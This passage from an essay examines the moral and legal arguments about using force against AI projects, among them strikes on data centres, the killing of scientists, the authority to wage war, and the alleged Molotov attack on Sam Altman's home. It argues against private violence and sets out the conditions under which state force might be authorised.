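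On McMahan's account, a reasonable mistake does not exempt anyone from liability, including the attacker. In another of his cases, a frightened resident mistakes a murderer's harmless twin for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. The resident's belief is reasonable, but the twin may still kill him in self-defence. A government that bombs an AI project on a sincere but false belief about its danger is in the resident's position. The people who planned and flew the mission would be liable instead of the project's staff, who could defend themselves.

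Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can be liable to harm that averts no threat. *Duty and Liability* (Tadros 2012) lists, among McMahan's conditions for liability, that killing the person is necessary to avert the threat. Bazargan also makes necessity a condition of liability. On this internalist view, killing a researcher wrongs her if the project would carry on without her. Externalists reply that liability depends on what she has done, not on what options the attacker has. They worry that internalism would allow a murderer to fight back whenever his victim could have escaped by running away. Helen Frowe takes a middle position, on which the harm must be a means of averting the threat but need not be the mildest one available.

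The dispute changes little for anyone planning a strike, since most externalists agree that pointless killing is wrong even if it doesn't wrong the person killed. It matters more to the researcher and her family, because it affects whether she may resist and whether anyone owes them compensation.

### The Iranian scientists

The law of armed conflict asks a narrower question than the philosophers do. Civilians are immune from attack unless, and only while, they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a three-part test for this, and an act has to meet every part:

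- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects.
- **Direct causation:** there is a direct causal link between the act, or a military operation of which it is an integral part, and that harm.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the design of the act is to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

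Lawyers argued over this test after Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* reports that at least 14 nuclear scientists are believed to have been killed, and that Israel, unusually, claimed responsibility at once. Michael Schmitt, who had taken part in the ICRC's expert meetings, applied the test in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He thinks a nuclear weapon would meet the threshold even if Iran never used it, because possessing one would constrain Israel's operations. A scientist who knowingly works on a weapons programme also has the required nexus.

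The hard part is deciding whether a person's work causes harm directly enough for them to lose protection from attack. The ICRC says the harm must follow in a single causal step, which excludes scientific research and weapons design unless they are integral to a specific military operation. Schmitt thinks this test is too strict and would instead consider how critical a person's work is to the fighting. The ICRC's guidance notes that some experts doubted whether scientists should stay protected in extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. Schmitt leans towards judging the Israeli attacks lawful but says he lacks the facts to decide.

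The United States has long taken a more permissive view. Hays Parks, an Army lawyer, argued that civilian scientists in key positions in a vital weapons programme could be lawful targets, and the US government still denies that the whole treaty rule on direct participation is customary law. Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann call this a minority view in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) and conclude that the scientists remained civilians and that killing them deliberately was a war crime.

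Moral philosophy may be more permissive than the majority legal view. *Assassination* (2014), an article on the earlier killings of Iranian scientists, suggests that scientists who make weapons may in some cases be morally liable to direct harm. But researchers at AI companies, unlike weapons scientists, are typically not building something whose purpose is to kill or threaten.

Even the American view gives little support for killing AI researchers to prevent a catastrophe, because it concerns weapons programmes in wartime. A commercial project that might escape control isn't designed to help one army against another, so it fails the nexus requirement regardless of causation. The test does not apply at all outside an armed conflict. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* warns that governments which invoke self-defence against individuals are using rules written for intense wars between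 states to shield isolated killings in peacetime, and that some want to make weapons designers and nuclear scientists legitimate targets.

Killing named individuals also looks like punishment without a trial. *Law and Policy of Targeted Killing* (2010) notes that in counterterrorism the target gets no warning and no chance to argue innocence, and no impartial body assesses guilt. The lack of these safeguards would be a serious defect if the targets were AI researchers, because each researcher's liability depends on what they knew and contributed.

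### The Amazon data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone came down near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware listed a ride-hailing and delivery platform, two payments firms and three large UAE banks among those affected. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported more than 24 hours of disruption across the Gulf, and in September *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the Amazon sites were still offline.

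Iranian state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activity. Channels linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard later named 18 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi AI firm G42, as "legitimate targets" for enabling American and Israeli operations, according to The Express Tribune (2026). In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain, citing Amazon's support for the American military's use of AI, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026).

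A building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The fullest analysis, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, found no public evidence that any military was using the centres, and noted that American rules generally require defence data to be kept inside the United States or on its bases. An attacker in doubt must presume that a building is civilian and resolve the doubt before attacking, so Iran could not lawfully bomb the centres to find out whether they had a military use. If they had no present or planned military use, the strikes were unlawful, but the analysis gives no final verdict because the facts are missing.

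Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, go further and call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They add that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran a few days later, in strikes that also risked being indiscriminate.

The law would be less clear if the sites had served both soldiers and banks. The United States and Israel hold that such a building is a military objective as a whole, so an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside when assessing proportionality. The ICRC would count it. Under either view, Dubai customers' loss of access to their bank accounts would count only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

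These rules are poorly suited to the fear of superintelligence. In wartime, a data centre can be a lawful target if it serves the armed forces, even by running a routine planning tool, but not merely because it is training a system that might kill everyone. According to Just Security, even having trained a military AI system in the past is not enough, because the test is current or planned use. In both Iranian cases, a war was under way or had just begun, and the legal argument depended on what the targets contributed to military power. Neither case supports attacking a company in peacetime on the grounds that its product might be dangerous.

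In April 2026 an Iranian Revolutionary Guard general threatened a site built for AI, publishing satellite imagery of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Small Wars Journal, he was threatening to retaliate if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, and the threat was unrelated to the danger of AI.

### Force against the host state

Amazon is an American company, but the data centres Iran hit were in the UAE and Bahrain. Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment of the two countries, which went well beyond the data centres, began an armed conflict with both. An attack on an AI company would likewise be force against the country where it took place, and a company may have computers in several countries. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that strikes on data centres in neutral states could widen a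 war.

Some governments claim an exception under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which holds that a state under attack from an armed group based abroad may strike the group there without the host's consent if the host can't or won't stop it. The United States used the doctrine in 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria. The doctrine isn't in the UN Charter, and governments including Mexico's and Brazil's have objected to it. Critics also complain that the attacking state decides for itself whether the host is willing.

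This doctrine fits badly when a state lawfully permits AI development. The doctrine presupposes an attack, and the AI company has not made one. Nor is the state failing to enforce its law, since the law allows the work. The United States and China can stop the companies on their territory. If they are unwilling to, it is because they judge the risk differently or think the benefits are worth it.

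States have a duty not to knowingly let their territory be used to harm other states. One can reasonably argue that hosting a reckless AI project breaches this duty, if the danger is as great as proponents of that argument think. But the usual remedies for such a breach are protests, legal claims and countermeasures short of force.

Attacks would probably fall on weaker host states. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". A small state that hosts a large foreign-owned data centre has no nuclear weapons to protect it, though it may have little say over what the owner trains there.

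MAIM avoids part of this problem because its target is a rival government rather than a company. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage self-defence. Even if so, a government that merely lets its companies do research is not clearly pursuing dominance.

A state that signed the MIRI treaty would at least have agreed to its limits. It would know what might follow a breach, because Scher and colleagues spell out the threat of force that similar agreements often leave implicit. Lawyers could still dispute whether a state can consent in advance to an attack it later opposes. If a state never signed, calling it "unwilling" would mean only that it disagrees with the treaty.

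## Who could authorise force

A state that never signed the treaty could fairly ask who gave its members the right to enforce it. Just war theory treats this as a question of legitimate authority, which Thomas Aquinas listed first among the conditions of a just war in the thirteenth century. Aquinas thought a private person had no right to start a war, because someone with a grievance can take it to "the tribunal of his superior". A sovereign has no superior to appeal to and is responsible for the common good. The rule also had a practical purpose, since many lords and knights in medieval Europe claimed a right to fight and church lawyers wanted to take it away from most of them.

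### Why authority might matter

Philosophers use the term "legitimate authority" for two different claims, which *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War* (Parry 2017) separates. The restrictive claim is that a war is wrong, however good its cause, unless a body with the right standing wages it. The permissive claim is that people who fight for such a body may do things that would be wrong for a private person, such as killing enemy soldiers in an unjust war.

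Many recent philosophers, including McMahan, Frowe and Cécile Fabre, reject both. Parry calls them reductivists. They think the morality of war is the morality of ordinary self-defence on a larger scale. If every killing in a war is justified, because the victim is liable or the death is the lesser evil, they think authority adds nothing to the justification. A review of Fabre's *Cosmopolitan War* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her claim that "individuals can wage war in a private capacity". On this view a state's right to fight comes from its members' rights to defend themselves, and people keep those rights when no state will act for them.

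Christopher Finlay also allows that non-state groups may sometimes fight, but asks more of them than of states. Finlay holds that a group claiming to act for the victims of injustice needs moral authority to do so. Steinhoff (2014), in *Finlay on Legitimate Authority*, disputes this extra requirement and thinks any individual who decides responsibly can be a legitimate authority. *Legitimate Authority, War, and the Ethics of Rebellion*, by Finlay, Parry and Wrange, also discusses national liberation movements, the usual examples in this debate. Such a movement can at least identify a people it hopes to represent.

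Parry tries to defend the restrictive version by appealing to consent. If Angela attacks Vicky, and Vicky competently refuses Rachel's help, it seems wrong for Rachel to defend her. Authority to wage war would then require the consent of the people the war is for. This requirement is much harder to apply to groups. Suppose kidnappers are torturing ten people, and eight of them refuse an armed rescue because they are committed to nonviolence. Parry thinks a rescuer may still shoot the kidnappers to save the two who want help. But if one willing victim is enough, the consent requirement rules out almost nothing, and anyone who attacked an AI project could name himself as the willing victim.

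Parry replies that war usually differs from the kidnapping in ways that call for wider consent. Wars often defend things that belong to a group, such as self-determination. They endanger the people they are meant to help, and kill bystanders for the sake of people who may not want the benefit. If we extend the argument to AI projects, the last two points clearly apply, because a strike could start a war that kills many of the people it was supposed to save. The first probably applies too, since societies have to decide together how much risk to accept from a technology.

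Everyone alive has a stake in that decision, and no group speaks for everyone. Yudkowsky notes that most people seem to dislike the idea of superintelligence when surveyed, but disliking it does not amount to authorising an airstrike. A campaign group that attacked an AI project would therefore fail Finlay's test. It would probably fail Fabre's as well, because she drops the requirement of authority but keeps the others, including last resort.

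Soldiers ordered to carry out a strike would rely on the permissive version. Parry defends a limited form of it with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an authority can bind people if obeying it helps them follow the reasons that already apply to them better than their own judgement would. An air crew has no way to assess a foreign training run, so deferring to a government could make sense if the government were good at assessing such runs, but there is little reason yet to think that any government is. Parry also thinks the duty to obey lapses when a soldier has good evidence that the authority is lying, incompetent or otherwise compromised. An international inspectorate with access to the sites might earn this kind of authority over time.

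### Deciding before and reviewing after

Among existing bodies, the UN Security Council has the best legal claim to authorise force. The UN Charter, which nearly every state has accepted, lets it do so against a "threat to the peace", even without an armed attack. It could therefore approve a preventive strike that no state could justify as self-defence. But each of its five permanent members has a veto, and they include the two leading AI powers. The Council would be unable to act against the projects most likely to produce superintelligence, though it could act against a data centre in a small country.

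In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), written after the invasion of Iraq, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose a way to authorise preventive force without giving any member of the Security Council a veto. They accept that such force can sometimes protect people's basic rights, but they don't trust governments to decide on it alone. A state would first have to present its evidence to the Council, which could approve the plan by a large majority. The state would also agree in advance to an impartial review afterwards. If the reviewers found the action unjustified, the attackers would face penalties, such as compensating the country they had attacked. If the reviewers found it justified, the states that had opposed it would have to share the costs. If the Council failed to act responsibly, a coalition of democracies could consider the request on similar terms.

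This arrangement is attractive because it penalises both exaggerating a threat and obstructing a good case for force. Article XII of the MIRI draft does much less to penalise either.

| | Buchanan and Keohane | Article XII |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves force beforehand | A large majority of the Security Council, or a coalition of democracies | Any single party, for itself |
| Who reviews it afterwards | An impartial body | The treaty's Executive Council |
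| If the force was unjustified | The attackers face penalties they accepted in advance | Measures may follow under another article |
| If opponents were wrong to object | They share the costs | No provision |

Under Article XII, the party that wants to strike judges for itself whether its evidence is credible, and it may delay its public statement until "security permits". Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation. That could keep a strike from turning into a war, but it also removes one reason a government would hesitate to strike. Because the coalition would depend on the United States and China, the Executive Council might find it hard to condemn either.

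Review after the fact is also harder for AI than for the weapons Buchanan and Keohane had in mind. Inspectors could search Iraq after the invasion and establish that the suspected weapons weren't there. Reviewers of a strike on a data centre could count the chips, read the surviving records and ask what the attacker had known. They might well catch a government that had lied, but they couldn't find out whether the system would have escaped human control, since it would never have existed. The prospect of paying compensation also wouldn't deter a government that sincerely expected everyone to die if it didn't strike.

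Prior approval therefore matters more for AI. The drafters left it out because of the speed of the threat. That is a good reason if an AI system is already improving itself, but a poor one for most of what Article XII covers, because a large data centre takes many months to build and governments would usually have time to vote.

A state outside the treaty has an even stronger complaint. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme could also authorise force against a state that objected, but that state would normally belong to the UN and could claim compensation if the reviewers sided with it. Article XII gives an outsider no vote and no right to compensation. The treaty's members can argue that an unsafe project threatens their citizens too, wherever it is. That would give them standing to object, and perhaps to defend themselves if the danger were clear, but it wouldn't make them impartial judges of whether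 the danger was clear.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Private persons have a much weaker claim to authorise force than any of these bodies. On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that no one was injured. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to kill Altman, and after the attack went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that argued against AI and called for the killing of AI executives and investors.

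The man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home faces federal charges as well as state charges that include attempted murder. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reported his not guilty plea in the state case in May. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. In July, a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The law presumes him innocent unless a court convicts him.

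If the allegations are true, the attack was vigilante action, meaning that a private person used force without legal authority in the name of preventing harm. Altman, quoted by Local News Matters, acknowledged "sincere concern" about the technology and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Campaigners against AI condemned the attack, but some critics blamed them for it, arguing that anyone who really believed AI would kill everyone would have to approve of such violence.

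### Lawful force and replaceable people

Yudkowsky answered that charge in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, partly by explaining what makes force tolerable. In a state that works well, Yudkowsky argues, force is "predictable and avoidable". It comes from a short list of sources, and people can stay safe by learning the rules and following them. People can live under even bad laws in a way they cannot live under random attacks. Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence to work like this, so that Altman need fear only the ordinary force of the law.

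Private violence would also fail. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the company down, its owners would appoint someone else. If one AI company collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have used. If a researcher died just before making a discovery, someone else would make a similar one a few months later. A ban has to cover the whole world because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people anywhere. Only governments acting together could impose such a ban. Yudkowsky compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't help however sure the parent was of the diagnosis.

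This slightly overstates the case. A discovery that comes a few months late has still been delayed, so replaceability shows that the benefit would be small rather than zero. But the harms could easily outweigh that benefit. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that frightened companies would speed up, cancel outside audits and shut out anyone sympathetic to safety concerns, and that China would stop dealing with a movement it associated with terrorism. These predictions are guesses, but the last outcome would be especially damaging for people whose whole plan depends on a US-China agreement.

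Replaceability is also a problem for states. If destroying one company changes little because others take its place, a government that bombs one data centre while the rest of the world keeps training will achieve little more than a private attacker would. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a strike makes sense only to enforce a ban that already covers nearly everyone. This is consistent with strikes under the treaty, provided the great powers have joined it, but it counts against a state that would sabotage a rival under MAIM and then continue its own work.

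### Evidence on violent protest

Yudkowsky adds that, statistically, nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often. In the best-known study, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. Most of those campaigns sought to topple a government or win independence, so the comparison may not apply to a movement that wants a new law.

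Experiments on public opinion come a little closer. Orazani, Tabri and colleagues combined a number of them in a 2021 meta-analysis, *Social Movement Strategy (Nonviolent vs. Violent) and the Garnering of Third-Party Support*. Participants read news reports about real or invented protests and said how favourably they viewed the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.12.

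The experiments give campaigners a reason to stay peaceful, but they don't establish that violence loses support for a cause. They measured what onlookers thought just after reading an article, but what legislators do over several years matters more. Protest is also a broad category, and an attempt to kill someone at home would presumably repel more people than a riot. Violence sometimes works by intimidating people, which a survey of onlookers would miss. Yudkowsky's conclusion is probably right, but it depends more on how the AI industry works than on these statistics.

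### Lawful force and state force can come apart

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay accepted that predictable force is better than chaotic force but denied that state force is always predictable and private force always chaotic. In this reader's view, Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament was upholding rules that the king was breaking. Governments can also be arbitrary, punishing some people and sparing others for the same act.

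This objection is fair and applies to some of the proposals for state force. A covert cyberattack on a rival's AI project is an act of state, but the rival may have had no published rule to follow and no way to know it was about to break one. Article XII is better in this respect because its limits are public. Even so, an outside government would have to guess how each party to the treaty might interpret the evidence against it.

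The objection helps private attackers much less. Parliament was an established institution that could claim to represent a large part of the country. Anybody can announce a rule, so a lone attacker doesn't gain similar authority just because his rule is clear and AI companies only have to stop. Some people think that slowing AI down will cause deaths by delaying new medicines, and they could as easily threaten the campaigners who want to slow it. Such rules conflict, so nobody can stay safe by obeying them all.

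### Why it would be wrong even if it worked

Other readers were uneasy that the essay spends so long on whether violence would work. If that were the only argument against violence, it would fail once someone found a victim the industry could not replace. Yudkowsky denies believing that terrorism would be acceptable if it worked, and has pointed to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which argues that people evolved to find good-sounding reasons for exempting themselves from moral rules. Someone who concludes that murder would save the world should therefore suspect their own reasoning.

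That warning about the attacker's judgement is sound, but it leaves out the victim. An executive or researcher has a right not to be killed, and a private attacker decides alone, without a hearing, whether they have lost it. The attacker also acts in the name of billions of people who haven't agreed to it, which Parry's consent requirement is meant to prevent. In a country with open courts and elections, the attacker does a further wrong by overriding the judgement of fellow citizens, who have as much right as he does to decide how to treat a shared danger.

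Reductivists can't turn this into an absolute ban, because they would let a bystander shoot someone who was about to set off a bomb in a crowd, even without official authorisation. But the bystander can see the bomb, knows who is holding it and can be fairly sure that shooting will stop the explosion. Nobody who attacks an AI company today has comparable knowledge of the threat, who is responsible for it or whether the attack would prevent it.

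### One mistaken judge is enough

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg give a more general reason for restraint in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose many well-meaning people could each take some drastic step alone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. The step happens if even one of them judges it too favourably. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

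Requiring a few of them to agree makes a large difference.

| How many of the 100 must favour acting | Chance of a wrongful act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and real judgements aren't independent. People worried about AI read many of the same writers and may make the same mistakes. If they do, agreement among them offers less protection than the table suggests. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position discuss the decision, defer to the group or an institution, and ask why nobody else with the same information has acted. Someone planning an attack in secret can't discuss the decision and has already decided not to defer.

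The unilateralist's curse also applies to AI companies, since it takes only one developer who underestimates the danger to build a dangerous system. This is a good argument for a common rule on what anyone may build, but the curse applies just as much to the governments enforcing that rule. If 50 states joined the treaty and each independently had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to strike, there would be a 39% chance that at least one did. Requiring three states to agree would cut the chance of a wrongful strike to 1.4%.

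Vetoes create the opposite problem, because a single state can block a justified action. If each of the Security Council's five permanent members independently had a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing such an action, the chance of a veto would be 41%. Requiring a large majority, as Buchanan and Keohane propose, avoids both problems because no state could start or prevent a war alone. States would still have to create such a body, and the permanent members would have to give up their vetoes over preventive force.
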